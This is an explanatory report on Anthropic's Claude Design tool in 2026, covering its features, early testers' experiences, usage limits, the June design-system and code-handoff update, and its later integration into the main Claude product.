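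Anthropic called the last use "frontier design" and suggested it for anyone. It covers prototypes with voice, video, 3D graphics, AI features or shaders, which are small programs that produce visual effects. As a demonstration, Anthropic's staff made an interactive 3D globe with controls for its appearance. Valiukas found that a page could send questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, while someone was using the page. A designer could therefore prototype a customer-service chatbot that really answers questions, which is difficult to do with linked pictures of screens.

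### An illustrative project

The following project is invented, but it uses only features that Anthropic or early users have described.

A product manager for a tennis court booking app has written a one-page brief in Word. Many new users leave when the app asks for their bank card before showing them any courts, so she wants the app to ask for it later. She needs a prototype of the new sign-up flow and a five-slide deck to persuade her director.

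She uploads the brief and captures the header and buttons from the company's website. Then she types: "Using the attached brief, make a clickable sign-up flow for phones with three screens: enter your email, choose a club, see today's free courts. Start with wireframes." Parrott recommends wireframes for early ideas because Claude makes them faster and focuses on structure.

Claude asks whether people can sign up with a Google account and what the app should show someone who has no club nearby. The brief doesn't cover the second point. She decides that the app should list the three nearest clubs, however far away they are.

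Three plain screens appear on the canvas. She clicks through them and notices that a user who mistypes an email address can't go back to fix it. This affects more than one screen, so she uses the chat to ask for back buttons, and then for the website's colours and fonts. The second screen has a long list of clubs, and she attaches a comment to it asking for a search box instead. She changes the label on a button from "Submit" to "Find my club" by typing over it. On the last screen, only four courts fit without scrolling, so she asks for a slider that controls the row height and moves it until six fit.

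The prototype now looks finished, but the search box only searches a short list of clubs that Claude made up, and entering an email address doesn't create an account. Engineers would still have to connect the screens to the company's real clubs, bookings and customer records. Parrott advises people to use Claude Code for software that customers will rely on.

For the deck, she asks for five slides covering the problem, the evidence, the new flow, the work required and the decision she needs from the director. Claude can take the first three from the brief and the prototype. The brief has no estimate of the work required, so Claude might leave that slide vague or fill it with a plausible guess. According to Valiukas, Anthropic instructs Claude to ask before adding content, which should reduce the risk. She still has to check every number against her own sources before showing the deck.

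She sends her team a link to the prototype and gives a designer permission to edit it. The director gets the deck as a PowerPoint file. The slide about the new flow will probably contain still pictures of the three screens, since PowerPoint can't normally run a web prototype inside a slide. She can also send the director the prototype link if the director wants to try the flow.

### A complement or a rival

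Anthropic presented Claude Design as a complement to other companies' design products. Its announcement included an endorsement from Canva. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Launches Claude Design, Figma Stock Immediately Nosedives* attributes the endorsement to Canva's chief executive, Melanie Perkins, who described people starting with ideas and drafts in Claude Design and then refining and publishing them in Canva. Anthropic told VentureBeat that it wanted to fit in with the tools teams already used, not replace them. It cited the Canva, PowerPoint and PDF exports and its plans to let other products connect to Claude Design.

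Canva had its own reasons to support this account. Since July 2025, millions of people had used Canva from inside Claude. On the day Claude Design launched, Canva introduced an HTML import feature that let people edit AI-made pages by dragging and dropping. If people make more drafts with AI, they could bring more work to Canva to finish.

Claude Design probably involves Canva only when a user chooses to export a finished design there, though reports differ. Parrott and Valiukas both describe Claude making the design itself, in HTML. According to Canva's announcement, Canva's own AI model then converts the exported design into an editable one. Somebody who exports a deck to PowerPoint instead may never open Canva. The Next Web's *Canva becomes the design layer inside Claude with new Anthropic partnership* describes a tool that creates designs using Canva's "Design Engine", which would give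 Canva a part in every project. That is probably a misunderstanding, because Canva's announcement uses the same phrase but describes a process that starts at export.

Many reporters treated the tool as a rival. Keegan wrote that Anthropic had won business customers with tools for coding and spreadsheets and was now "going after design apps". Gizmodo reported that Anthropic described the product as complementary, but noted that investors appeared to see it as competition. VentureBeat found Anthropic's claim hard to accept entirely, partly because Krieger had left Figma's board three days earlier.

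When Claude Design launched, most of Figma's users weren't designers, and Adobe had Express for office workers. VentureBeat therefore overstated the difference when it also argued that Figma and Adobe assume a trained designer is involved, while Claude Design lets founders, product managers and marketers work without one. Both companies already wanted the same untrained users as Anthropic, which is a stronger reason to call the products rivals.

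Anthropic's claim is more convincing for Canva than for Figma. The April version could send a design directly to Canva, but Anthropic listed no export to Figma, even though Gizmodo cites an estimate that Figma had 80% to 90% of the market for website and app design. In February, Figma had introduced Code to Canvas, which turns code from tools like Claude Code into editable Figma designs. A determined user might have moved a design that way, but Anthropic didn't mention it at launch.

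Claude Design overlapped even with Canva. Anthropic recommended it for presentations and social media posts, which people also make in Canva. The Next Web thought that Claude's designs were good enough for internal presentations and quick mock-ups but still needed human work before publication, and that Canva would have a role as long as they did.

Walter and Woolery (2026), in *The Roundup*, also thought the tool could take some of the market from Figma later in the year as it improved. After using it for a few days, they didn't consider it a "Figma killer (yet)".

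## What early users and testers found, April to June 2026

Anthropic says more than one million people used Claude Design in its first week. The figure shows wide curiosity, but subscribers could try the tool at no extra cost, and the figure doesn't separate people who finished a design from people who opened the tool once.

Anthropic's launch announcement also quoted two customers who said they worked faster with the tool. Brilliant, which makes interactive lessons, reported that its most complex pages had taken more than 20 prompts to recreate in other tools but only 2 in Claude Design. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reported that work that used to take a week of passing briefs, mock-ups and reviews back and forth now took one conversation. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic* identifies the speakers as Olivia Xu, a senior product designer at Brilliant, and Aneesh Kethini,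 a product manager at Datadog.

Anthropic picked both quotes to promote its product, so neither would come from a disappointed customer. The numbers are also hard to interpret. Xu didn't name the other tools, and her team was recreating pages, which is easier than designing new ones because everybody knows what the result should look like. Kethini compared the length of a conversation with a calendar week, much of which people probably spent waiting for one another.

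A fair comparison would give designers of similar skill the same briefs, assign the tools at random and define in advance what counts as finished. Judges would then score the results without knowing which tool made each one. The recorded time would include repairs and abandoned attempts.

### What the testers made

Independent testers mostly liked the first drafts. Ben Patterson of PCWorld, who isn't a designer, typed one sentence asking for an interactive graphic that explains AI tokens to everyday users. Claude asked him about the audience and style, produced a draft within five minutes and finished three variations in about 25 minutes. The draft was close to what he wanted, with clear text and places where readers could type words and watch the token count change. He then mistook the undo button for a back button and wiped out all the files, so Claude had to rebuild them.

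MacStories' *Hands-On with Anthropic Labs’ Claude Design Preview* describes two projects from the first weekend. One was an iPad app that presents saved articles and links like a magazine. The reviewer supplied screenshots of a similar app, got a better first version than expected, and refined it mostly by attaching comments to parts of the screen. Claude Code then turned the prototype into an app that displayed the reviewer's real saved links. The other was a way to split long social media posts. Claude suggested a slider, which was a good start but needed changes. The reviewer ran into some bugs and couldn't easily tell the Tweaks panel from the Edit button, but found that changing the design was much faster than in Claude Code alone.

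Martelaro and Saffer, who teach human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, discussed using Claude Design on their podcast in April 2026. Nik Martelaro asked for wireframes of a new website for his lab, with several layouts to choose from. He also gave Claude an outline for a talk and a rough sketch of how he likes his slides, and it followed the sketch without a written description. He called the new slides a "huge improvement" over a PowerPoint deck he had requested from Claude a week earlier, outside Claude Design, in which it couldn't keep the titles in the same place from slide to slide.

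Dan Saffer tried something harder, an app based on his daughter's idea for a startup, with a calendar, search and social features. Claude added a couple of clever features he hadn't thought of. It also added a notification icon that did nothing, and it left out what the app's users would care about most. Saffer fixed the omission with another prompt, but only because he knew the users well enough to notice it. That is a difficulty for a tool that Anthropic also recommends to people without design training, and Claude's opening questions help only if the user knows the answers.

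Walter and Woolery redesigned the home page of a personal website and found that Claude Design struggled with responsive design, which adapts a page's layout to phones and larger screens. After a 48-hour test, Karo recommended the tool for first drafts in *Claude Design Review* (2026) but called it weak at photorealistic pictures and live collaboration. Anthropic had already acknowledged the weakness in collaboration.

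Aufait UX, a design agency, published the most negative test in an undated article. One of its designers gave Claude Design, Google Stitch and Figma Make the same brief, brand colours and visual references for a sales app at iD Fresh Food, which delivers perishable food to shops in India and the Middle East. The initial screens looked complete but didn't reflect what salespeople needed to see first. A rough wireframe improved them, but after several rounds the team still preferred the version it had designed in Figma.

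This is weaker evidence against Claude Design than it looks. The article lists specific faults in the screens from Stitch and Figma Make, such as poor spacing and unclear reading order. For Claude Design, it lists what the designer checked but not what they found, and adds that the conversation made refinement easier. Aufait UX's own team had followed salespeople on their routes and would have struggled to put everything they learned into a brief. The agency also sells the research and design work that it concludes AI can't replace.

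Most of these people tried one to three projects, and none reported running the same prompt several times to see how much the results varied. Their tests are good evidence that Claude Design could produce an attractive draft quickly, but they can't show how often it would.

### A recognisable style

Martelaro thought everything the tool made for him looked good "in the way that a lot of things look good today", but felt something was missing. In *What is Claude Design?*, Rebelo (2026) made a time-tracking app and other pages, and described a house style of serif fonts, yellowish colours, card layouts and accent bars. He said it looked good but soon became repetitive.

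Anthropic had tried to prevent this. In the standing instructions that Valiukas found, the company warns Claude against overused fonts and tells it to offer three or more variations. But Inter and Roboto are both sans-serif, so avoiding common fonts like these may lead Claude to use serifs more often, and users then see a different cliché. Rebelo's observation fits that explanation, though he didn't test it.

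The usability expert Jakob Nielsen (2026) expected the same weakness, arguing in *UX Roundup* that Claude Design's pages tend to be consistent but generic, drifting towards the average of well-designed products. He also expected it to do badly at things that are hard to put into words, such as the timing of an animation or how a control feels to touch. His article is an analysis and doesn't report a test of his own. He thought the next release would improve on these points.

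Anthropic's answer to similar-looking designs was the design system. Nielsen reports that Ryan Mather, an Anthropic designer, advises users to spend time setting one up and to upload their existing product's main screens before designing anything new. Walter and Woolery thought the design system was the best reason to pay attention to Claude Design, because the other prompt-based tools they had tried all produced similar, generic pages.

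Claude took about five minutes to build Rebelo's design system, and he then had to approve or reject dozens of files covering colours, fonts and components. The web capture tool gave him a usable outline of an existing page but didn't reproduce images, logos or complex layouts. *I tried building a presentation in Claude Design* describes a deck made without any brand information as not terrible but in need of extensive changes. The article estimates that setting up a brand takes between 20 minutes and two hours, and the first good deck up to three hours. Later decks go faster because the user can save the first as a template.

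There is little evidence that the tool then followed a brand faithfully. Kethini said that its output stayed true to Datadog's guidelines. eesel AI's *Claude Design review 2026* (2026) reports second-hand that it consistently applied Victor Dibia's existing styles when Dibia, an AI researcher, used it to add an interactive globe to his website. Nobody in these accounts counted the wrong colours, fonts or components. Anthropic reworked this part of the tool in June.

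### Slides and code after export

Some of Claude Design's output became harder to edit once it left the tool. PowerPoint exports were the easiest to edit. Syracuse University's *Using Claude Design to Build a PowerPoint Presentation* tells staff that they can open and edit the file like any other, but warns that results vary. A deck can open normally but contain a substituted font or a chart that has become a picture. Moda, a design-software company, notes that Anthropic publishes nothing about how well the export preserves fonts, charts or effects. Moda hadn't tested the export itself, and suggests trying one typical deck first.

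Small edits in Claude Design could also be slow. Very Good Ventures' *From draft to deck* reports that the slides were good but that each change of wording took longer than in a chat, because Claude also had to fit the text to the slide and render it. Its solution was to write all the content in an ordinary Claude conversation first, then move to Claude Design for the layout.

Rebelo found that he could view the designs he sent to Canva but not fully edit them there, although at launch Canva had promised drag-and-drop editing. He may have hit an early fault or a design that Canva couldn't convert, but his article doesn't include enough detail to tell.

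The evidence on code is mixed. Xu called the move from prototype to finished product "seamless", and the MacStories reviewer's app worked after the handoff. Rebelo inspected the files and found that the handoff didn't separate HTML from CSS the way programmers usually do. If the styling sits inside each page, changing a brand colour can mean editing every page instead of one shared file. He advised users to have their coding agent set up a proper project structure before building further. These accounts can both be right, because Claude Code can rewrite untidy prototype code while it builds the real product, but a team that copies the prototype straight into its product keeps the untidy code.

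### Usage limits

Patterson's one request, with its three variations, used 80% of his weekly Claude Design allowance on the $20 Pro plan. He switched to Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, to repair the files he had lost, and the rest was gone five minutes later. He finished only because Anthropic had recently given subscribers some free credit. Walter and Woolery reached their limit while redesigning a single page. Saffer saw many similar complaints online that weekend.

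Rebelo found that each prompt with Sonnet 4.6 used 5% to 10% of the weekly Pro allowance, enough for 10 to 20 prompts a week. Patterson used far more on one prompt because he started with the recommended Opus 4.7 and got three versions. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of the work done or the allowance used. Brilliant's two prompts may have involved a lot of computing, and a user who doesn't need three versions can probably use much less of the allowance by asking for one.

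Claude Design had its own weekly limits, and design work did not count against the limits for chat or Claude Code. Anthropic's help page stated this, and early users confirmed it. Patterson saw a separate meter on launch day, Walter and Woolery saw one within days, and Rebelo still described one on 5 May. The launch announcement had left the point unclear with the phrase "uses your subscription limits", which probably meant the limits that came with a subscription, including a new one for design.

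A separate meter would also explain why the MacStories reviewer began spending purchased credit while part of the ordinary session allowance was still unused. The design allowance would have run out first.

Anthropic merged Claude Design's usage limits with those of Claude.ai and Claude Code in late May. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 28 May that users had begun to see a notice saying that Claude Design "now shares usage limits" with the other two products. Anthropic hadn't yet explained the change publicly, but its June announcement also said that the limits were shared.

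With the merger, subscribers who had been using up both allowances every week lost the extra one, but those who designed a lot and rarely chatted could now use the whole shared allowance for design. PiunikaWeb found reactions divided in roughly this way, with the loudest complaints from people who had relied on the separate quota.

Anthropic responded to the complaints on its help page, where it described the first allowances as beta-period limits that could change and offered paid credit to people who needed more. Its current product page, *Claude Design*, also warns that a full deck or design uses more of the limit than a typical message.

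### Studies of Claude's slides and interfaces

Several 2026 studies measured AI-made slides and interfaces more carefully than the reviewers could. They tested Claude models or other companies' products, not Claude Design itself, which adds its own instructions and checks to the model.

The system a model works in can change the quality of its slides. *Design First, Code Later* (May 2026) compared slides that Claude Haiku 4.5 made directly with slides it made inside a system that separates design from coding. An AI judge gave the direct slides an average score of 3.46 and the others 3.78. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, scored 3.34 when it worked directly.

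AI judges of slides aren't very reliable. *PresentBench* (March 2026) asked people to rank decks from five systems, none of them Claude. When an AI model ranked the same decks by overall quality, its rankings had a correlation of 0.258 with the human ones, compared with 0.664 for a human judge. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The AI's results were closer to human judgement when it checked many specific points instead.

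*SLIDEFORGE* (September 2026) is the closest study to the April product because it tested Opus 4.7, though inside Claude Code. The task was to reconstruct existing slides. People then looked at one slide at a time and guessed whether a human or an AI had made it. They judged 77.4% of Claude's slides to be AI-made, but also 23.6% of the human originals. These rates give a d′, the study's measure of how well people could tell the two apart, of about 1.5, where zero means they couldn't, so the difference was easy to see. People judged only 10.7% of the slides from the study's own system to be AI-made, which suggests that AI-made slides can avoid the tell-tale look. The participants weren't judging quality, so these results don't show whether Claude's slides were good.

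*Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, published July 2026) gave 24 interface tasks to each of five tools, including the ordinary Claude product. It first checked whether each tool had built what it said it would. A promised feature scored 1 if fully present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if missing, and the final score is the average. Claude scored 0.87, the highest of the five.

They also checked whether each interface followed two principles of good design that the task implied without stating. A booking form, for example, should help people recover from mistakes even if nobody asks for that. Claude did much worse here:

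| Kind of task | Claude: promised features built | Claude: implied principles met | ChatGPT: implied principles met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising information | 0.83 | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Visual style | 0.93 | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Interaction | 0.85 | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

Claude usually delivered what it had promised, but its promises often left out things users would need. Saffer's nonworking notification icon is the same kind of failure, and a non-designer could easily miss it in an attractive prototype. The tasks also banned outside software libraries, which may have made interactive features harder to build.

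Imteyaz and colleagues also report that the five tools' pages resembled one another more in appearance and layout than in colour, and that most pairs of tools differed by about the same amount. This supports the reviewers' complaints only a little, because the study had no human designs for comparison and so can't show that the tools' pages were more alike than five designers' pages would have been.

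*FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao et al., 2026) tested eleven newer models in November 2026 on 84 design tasks with 783 screens. The models worked directly in Figma, and professional designers compared pairs of results without knowing which models had made them. Claude Opus 5.5 won 78% of its comparisons and GPT-6 Astra won 68%, which implies that designers would choose Opus over Astra about 62% of the time. Opus was also one of three AI judges in a separate scoring exercise, but the designers' blind votes put it first too. The study is good evidence that Claude had become a strong design model by November. It can't show that the designs were good enough to use, because no human designer competed. It also tested a later model than the one early users had.

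### Accessibility

The reviewers said little about accessibility, meaning whether disabled people can use a page, for example with a keyboard or software that reads the screen aloud. The best evidence comes from *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026), a November study of 90 websites built by AI coding agents. The study included Claude Sonnet 5 as one of its four models, but not Claude Design.

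The researchers ran three automatic checkers while moving through each site as a visitor would. Their score combines two shares:

score = 100 × (1 − (share of page elements with a fault + share of guidelines broken) ÷ 2)

A site scores 89 if 12% of its elements are faulty and it breaks 10% of the guidelines the checkers cover. The sites averaged a score of 88.3 and about 80 faulty elements. None of the 90 sites was fully accessible, and every one had text too faint against its background. Sonnet 5 did best in the main comparison of models, averaging 92.9 over nine sites. The best and worst of three runs with identical instructions differed by 6.6 points on average, so a reviewer's single attempt could easily mislead.

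When the agents had general instructions for checking accessibility, the average accessibility score on 24 matched sites rose by 4 points, but the sites' score for working correctly fell by 19.

Three blind testers also tried a meal planner that Claude Code had built with Sonnet 5 without those instructions. It was among the better-scoring sites, and the automatic checkers had found that it broke only two guidelines, but the testers reported ten, seven and five problems.

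## The June 2026 update: company design systems and links to code

Any chatbot that can write HTML can make a web page, but Anthropic wanted Claude Design to also use information about what a company's buttons look like and where its engineers keep the code for them. The April version did this only loosely. Anthropic tried to fix that in the update of 17 June 2026, which also moved the tool from research preview to beta.

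### How Claude learned a company's style in April

In April, teams set up their design systems during onboarding. Anthropic's *Set up your design system in Claude Design*, a current guide that still covers the original site, lists what they could upload: code, screenshots, existing design files, slide decks, or single items such as a logo. One source was enough. Claude worked out the main colours, fonts and font sizes, components and usual spacing. Teams then tried the result on a test project and published it when they were satisfied, which made it the default for colleagues' new projects.

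Code is the most informative of these sources because programmers name things. A screenshot shows only that a button is green, while in the code Claude may find that the green is named "brand" and appears on every page. Designers call such named values design tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model reads.

Anthropic told product teams in a tutorial that once they had linked their code, prototypes would use their real components. Two outside testers found that this often didn't happen.

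Southleft's *Claude Design Is Not a Design Systems Tool. That's Okay* describes three or four hours of tests by a design systems specialist, who uploaded two complete systems. The first, Altitude, had a banner component with five layouts and four variants, but Claude invented its own when asked for an Altitude banner. The student dashboard it made with the second system looked decent, but the code contained handmade buttons instead of the system's Button component. A third design followed the tester's rough sketch faithfully but used purple-to-blue gradients that weren't part of the system.

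Claude did much better when there was no component to reuse. Altitude had no component for picking a range of dates and times, and Claude made a clean, on-brand one using only the system's colours, fonts and spacing.

Alice Moore of Builder.io reported a similar experience in *Claude Design Review* (2026). She put the match with her company's design system at "50%-75% at best", though this was an impression rather than a count. Both testers had something to gain from these results, since Builder.io sells a competing product and Southleft makes tools that connect AI to Figma. But Southleft's evidence is specific, and Parrott, the Anthropic designer who started Claude Design, acknowledged in Fast Company's *Anthropic’s updated Claude Design gives vibe coders—and their design overlords—more control* that the earlier version had applied design systems inconsistently.

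### The June version: import, check, correct

Anthropic rebuilt the design system import in June. Teams could now import one or more design systems from GitHub, where many companies store their code, or from design files and other uploads. According to Anthropic, Claude builds with the imported components, checks its draft against the design system and corrects the draft before the user sees it.

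Suppose the tennis booking company from the earlier example has a dark green brand colour, which its code records as #0B5D3B, and a component called Button. Its engineers wrote Button in React, a popular library for building pages out of components. A product manager asks for a page with a button that reads "Book court", and Claude's first draft contains this line:

```jsx
<button style={{ background: "#0F6B45", borderRadius: 12 }}>Book court</button>
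```

The draft breaks two rules. The green is slightly too light, with red, green and blue values of 15, 107 and 69 instead of 11, 93 and 59 (out of 255). Few people would notice this on a screen, but a program that compares the values would find it immediately. Claude also made a button from scratch when the company already has one.

Replacing the colour code would make the button look right but leave the second problem. The full correction uses the company's component:

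```jsx
<Button kind="primary">Book court</Button>
```

The page now takes its colour, corners and behaviour from Button. Any later change to Button will also apply to the page, which wouldn't happen with a handmade copy.

This example is invented, and Anthropic's guides don't explain how Claude carries out the check. In April, Valiukas saw a second copy of Claude inspect finished pages, but it reported a missing photograph rather than an off-brand colour. Exact values are easy to check, but a page with six buttons in the right green can still break a company's rule that each page should have one main action. Comparing colours with an approved list won't catch that mistake. Parrott told Fast Company that his team had been working on this less measurable side, getting Claude to follow a brand in the "qualitative, vibe-y ways" that professional designers want.

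The check also depends on the quality of the import. Anthropic warns that problems in a messy codebase or an incomplete file will carry over into the designs. If the booking company's code still contains three older button designs, Claude may treat one of them as the standard and change new pages to match it.

### Locking the system

Anthropic also introduced an administrator role in June. Administrators can approve one standard design system and stop other people from editing it, according to *Anthropic Adds Brand Controls, Code Sync to Claude Design* (Jungco, 2026). Jungco thought this might be the most important change for large organisations.

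Without a lock, a salesperson who prefers a brighter green could change the company's green for everyone. But the lock protects only the rules and doesn't ensure that each design follows them. It also stops ordinary users from fixing a mistake in the approved system, which helps the mistake spread.

Sharing a design system outside the company is less convenient. An outside user made one for Observable, a tool for charts and data, and explained in *Theme + Inputs in Claude Code Design* that Claude had no built-in way to share it, so other people had to re-import the published files.

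### The April handoff

Claude Design's other advantage over a general chatbot was its link to Claude Code. In April, when a user handed off a finished design, the tool packed the design files, the conversation and a page of instructions into a bundle and supplied a short prompt containing the bundle's web address. The user pasted this prompt into Claude Code, or another company's coding agent, which could then fetch the bundle and start building.

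The instructions from one bundle made in May are still online under the heading *CODING AGENTS*. They direct the agent to read the conversation first, because it shows what the user wanted and which version they settled on. The agent should then read the main design file and every file it depends on, and ask the user about anything unclear. It should take screenshots only if the user asks, since the code gives every size and colour exactly.

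The instructions also describe the designs as "prototypes, not production code". The agent is supposed to make the real product look identical to the prototype, using whatever technology the company uses, without copying the prototype's internal structure. Rebelo complained that the files were untidy, but Anthropic didn't intend them to go straight into a product. A user who never opened the instructions could easily have missed this.

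The bundle was a snapshot of the design. OrchestKit, a third-party tool that processes these bundles, warned users that they had to export and import the design again after every change. It also warned that a bundle could contain no design if Claude was still waiting for the user to answer a question.

### /design-sync and /design

In June, Anthropic added two commands that users type in Claude Code. The first, /design-sync, reads the components in a codebase on the developer's computer and copies the design system into Claude Design. Anthropic now recommends this command for companies that already have React components. For a brand that exists mainly as logos, fonts and written guidelines, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to build the design system in an ordinary chat.

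The second command, /design, let developers create, edit and sync design projects from the terminal, the text window where many programmers work. They could bring a design into their code, turn existing code into a live prototype, or ask Claude to do the whole job. Anthropic's *Week 34 · August 17–21, 2026* (2026) describes a more complex command that opens a canvas of alternative designs.

The two commands let work move in both directions between design and code. The booking company's engineers could run /design-sync so that the product manager's prototype started from the real Button. When she finished, Claude Code could find the same Button in the company's code and continue the work.

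An engineer who starts from a screenshot has to work much of this out again. The picture shows a green rectangle with rounded corners, but not which component it is, what it looks like when the court is already full, or whether it can be pressed from a keyboard. The existing Button component may already handle both the full state and keyboard use.

| What the engineer needs | Screenshot | April bundle | Design built from synced components |
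|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sizes and colours | Has to estimate them | In the code | In the code |
| Reasons for decisions | Has to ask | In the conversation, if anyone gave them | In the conversation, if anyone gave them |
| The company's components | Has to recognise them by eye | Often lookalikes, in the April tests | Named in the code, if Claude used them |
| Real data and server code | Missing | Missing | Missing |

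Some details can still get lost in the handoff. A prototype with tidy sample data may not show what happens when a search finds nothing or a payment fails, so Anthropic advises users to ask Claude for these cases beforehand. It also advises them to explain their decisions in the chat. If the product manager removes the side menu because users kept missing it, but doesn't write down the reason, an engineer may put it back.

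Another problem, Moore pointed out, is that the product keeps changing after a handoff, so a designer who reopens the project a few months later finds an outdated design. The new commands should help, because a developer can sync again or make a new prototype from the current code, but someone has to remember to do it.

Two practitioners interviewed for The New Stack's *Anthropic overhauled Claude Design to fix the handoff* (2026) disagreed about how much the update would help. Alfie Martin, who leads AI product design at ABM Industries, didn't think Claude Design had meaningfully reduced the back-and-forth between departments. Roman Martynenko, an engineer at Henry AI, was more hopeful and wanted to explore designs in the browser, then do the serious engineering in Claude Code, where Claude can see the whole codebase. Both gave their opinions within two days of the update, and neither reported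 results.

Alex Lieberman, a co-founder of the media company Morning Brew, called the handoff "seamless", according to Jungco. Xu had used the same word in April, before the rebuild, so we can't tell from Lieberman's praise whether the June update improved the handoff.

### Editing by hand

Anthropic also gave the canvas a new editor that let users drag, resize and align elements directly. In April, Moore could change fonts, colours, borders and margins herself, but she couldn't move elements and had to ask Claude for anything larger.

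A direct edit doesn't need the language model because the user has already decided what to change. Suppose three cards on a page start 40, 43 and 40 pixels from the left edge. To align them, the editor only has to replace 43 with 40 in the page's code, which ordinary software can do instantly. If the user asks Claude instead, the model has to interpret the request, find the right card and write the new code. Martin complained that this often takes longer than changing the detail yourself. The April sliders already saved their values without the model, and the new editor presumably works similarly.

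Dragging is more complicated on a web page than on a drawing because the layout determines where many elements sit, such as cards in a row. In the current version, using the keyboard to move one of these cards swaps it with its neighbour, while a freely placed card moves one pixel at a time.

Claude is still the better choice when a change affects the rest of the design. A picture stretched by hand to 600 pixels wide may look good on a laptop but run off the side of a phone screen, and somebody then has to rearrange the page for phones.

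Hand editing could also weaken the new brand controls. Anthropic describes a check on Claude's output, not on the user's edits, so a marketer may still be able to drag a logo into the wrong corner or choose an unapproved colour. When a user drags an element, the conversation contains no explanation for the engineer to read later. Mistakes can also be hard to reverse, because Claude Design has an undo command but still no version history.

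### Sending designs to other products

The June update let users send designs to Adobe, Base44, Canva, Gamma, Lovable, Miro, Replit, Vercel and Wix through connectors, which link Claude to other companies' software. Users had been able to send designs to Canva since April.

People can keep editing a design in Adobe Express, Canva or Gamma, and teams can discuss it on a shared whiteboard in Miro. Base44, Lovable and Replit turn it into a working app, and Vercel puts it online. Figma wasn't on the list, although Moore had complained in April that she couldn't export to it.

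Replit explains its transfer in more detail than the other companies do. The user opens the "Send to" menu in Claude, chooses Replit, gives Claude access to their Replit account and picks a workspace. Replit then creates a project containing the design as one web page file, with its layout, styling and images. Replit's AI agent immediately starts turning the page into a real app.

According to Replit's documentation, the transfer leaves out server code, stored data and interactive features such as working forms and navigation. The tennis company's page would arrive with its list of courts and its green button, but the agent would have to make the button work and set up somewhere to store the bookings. Replit advises users to check that the app still works after they refresh the page, which helps show whether it has saved anything.

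Replit's agent can also use up paid Replit credits, on top of the Claude allowance that went toward the design. The user has to let Claude access, create and manage apps in their Replit account, which is much broader permission than uploading one file requires. A company may want to review this access before employees start using the connector.

Wix's connector connects to Wix Headless, which provides the parts of a website that visitors don't see, such as stored data. The owner doesn't have to use Wix's page editor. In a statement that Anthropic published to promote the connector, Wix says designers can take a first sketch to a working product, but doesn't explain which parts it sets up automatically and which the designer still has to connect.

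### Fewer errors and fewer tokens

Anthropic also claimed that the average turn (one request and Claude's response) now used fewer tokens and that errors had fallen sharply, but it gave no figures for either. "Errors" could mean crashed chats, pages that didn't load or off-brand buttons.

The token claim is also of limited use because it is about tokens per turn, and people care about the total for a finished design. If a turn drops from 10,000 tokens to 8,000 but the user needs 13 turns instead of 10, the design uses 104,000 tokens instead of 100,000. If people use the new editor to make small fixes by hand, the remaining requests are mostly large, so the average turn could use more tokens even while the total falls.

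Parrott told Fast Company that his engineers had worked hard to get more out of the same number of tokens, but that is again Anthropic's own account. The New Stack said it was too early to know whether people would use up their allowances more slowly. Martin still found the tool expensive, though she may have been judging mostly by the April version. Outsiders would find it difficult to compare the two versions anyway, because the users who complained early on measured their usage against the old, separate allowance.

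Outside users have confirmed that some of the new features work. The Observable user made a design system that Claude could use, and Replit documents a step-by-step transfer. The claim that Claude now sticks to a company's design system needs a stricter test. A good one would be to upload the system Southleft used to the new version, request the same dashboard, and count how many buttons in the code are the company's own.

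## From separate site to part of Claude, August to December 2026

After the June update, Claude Design still had its own website, claude.ai/design, where users kept their projects, chats and design systems. Over the rest of the year Anthropic moved the tool into the main Claude product, starting in Claude Code.

### Artboards in Claude Code

On 17 August, Anthropic added a /design skill to Claude Code as a research preview. A skill is a set of instructions that Claude loads for a particular kind of task. This one opened a canvas of artboards (frames that each hold one design) so a developer could compare several versions side by side and edit them.

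The name was confusing because Claude Code already had the /design command from June, which mainly linked developers' code to Claude Design. The August skill was better suited to a developer who had no design yet. For example, an engineer at the tennis booking company who wanted to choose between three layouts for the list of free courts could use the skill to put all three on one canvas. If the product manager had already designed the page in Claude Design, the engineer could fetch it with the June command.

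Anthropic's current guide describes a single /design command that creates designs and moves them in and out of a codebase. Artboards are no longer limited to Claude Code, and any design in Claude is now a canvas of artboards, each holding layers of text, shapes and pictures. The August preview therefore looks like an early trial of the editor that other users got a month later.

When a user picks a text colour, the editor now rates its contrast with the background as good or poor. That should help with text that is too faint, the most common fault in the November study of AI-built websites, where it appeared on all 90. Keyboard users can move through a design and rearrange it, but they need a mouse or Claude's help to add a new piece of text.

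### The September merger

Anthropic announced the larger change on 16 September in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*. Until then, users chose between Chat, for questions and short tasks, and Cowork, for longer jobs such as writing a report from a folder of files. Now they type a request and Claude works out which kind of job it is. The same day, Anthropic made Claude Design available in any conversation and launched two related tools in beta: Claude Docs, for documents that colleagues write together with Claude, and Claude Slides, for presentations.

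Designers gain most from this when they have already discussed the work with Claude. A product manager who has spent half an hour talking through a sign-up flow can ask for a mock-up in the same conversation, without writing a brief and uploading it to another site. She can also start and edit a design on her phone, but she has to use the web or desktop version to change who can see it.

The rollout was gradual. *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Pro and Max subscribers would get the new version first, followed by the Team and Free plans. *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (Vonk, 2026) warned that people on the same plan might get it on different days and could not switch it on themselves. Enterprise administrators were to get at least 30 days' notice.

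### Reasons and objections

Anthropic's explanation, according to *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface* (Wheatley, 2026), was that many customers didn't know which tab to choose for a task. The choice mattered for slide decks, because Nik Martelaro had found in April that Claude Design was much better at them than ordinary Claude. A user who had tried only ordinary Claude might have concluded that it couldn't make slides.

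Nolan also saw commercial motives. A single product gives Anthropic a more direct relationship with its users, keeps them using it longer and makes it easier to bundle expensive features into a subscription. It may also appeal to companies that want to control their employees' use of AI from one place. Anthropic didn't give these reasons itself, but they fit with OpenAI's plan for a similar "superapp". Anthropic still kept Claude Code as a separate product.

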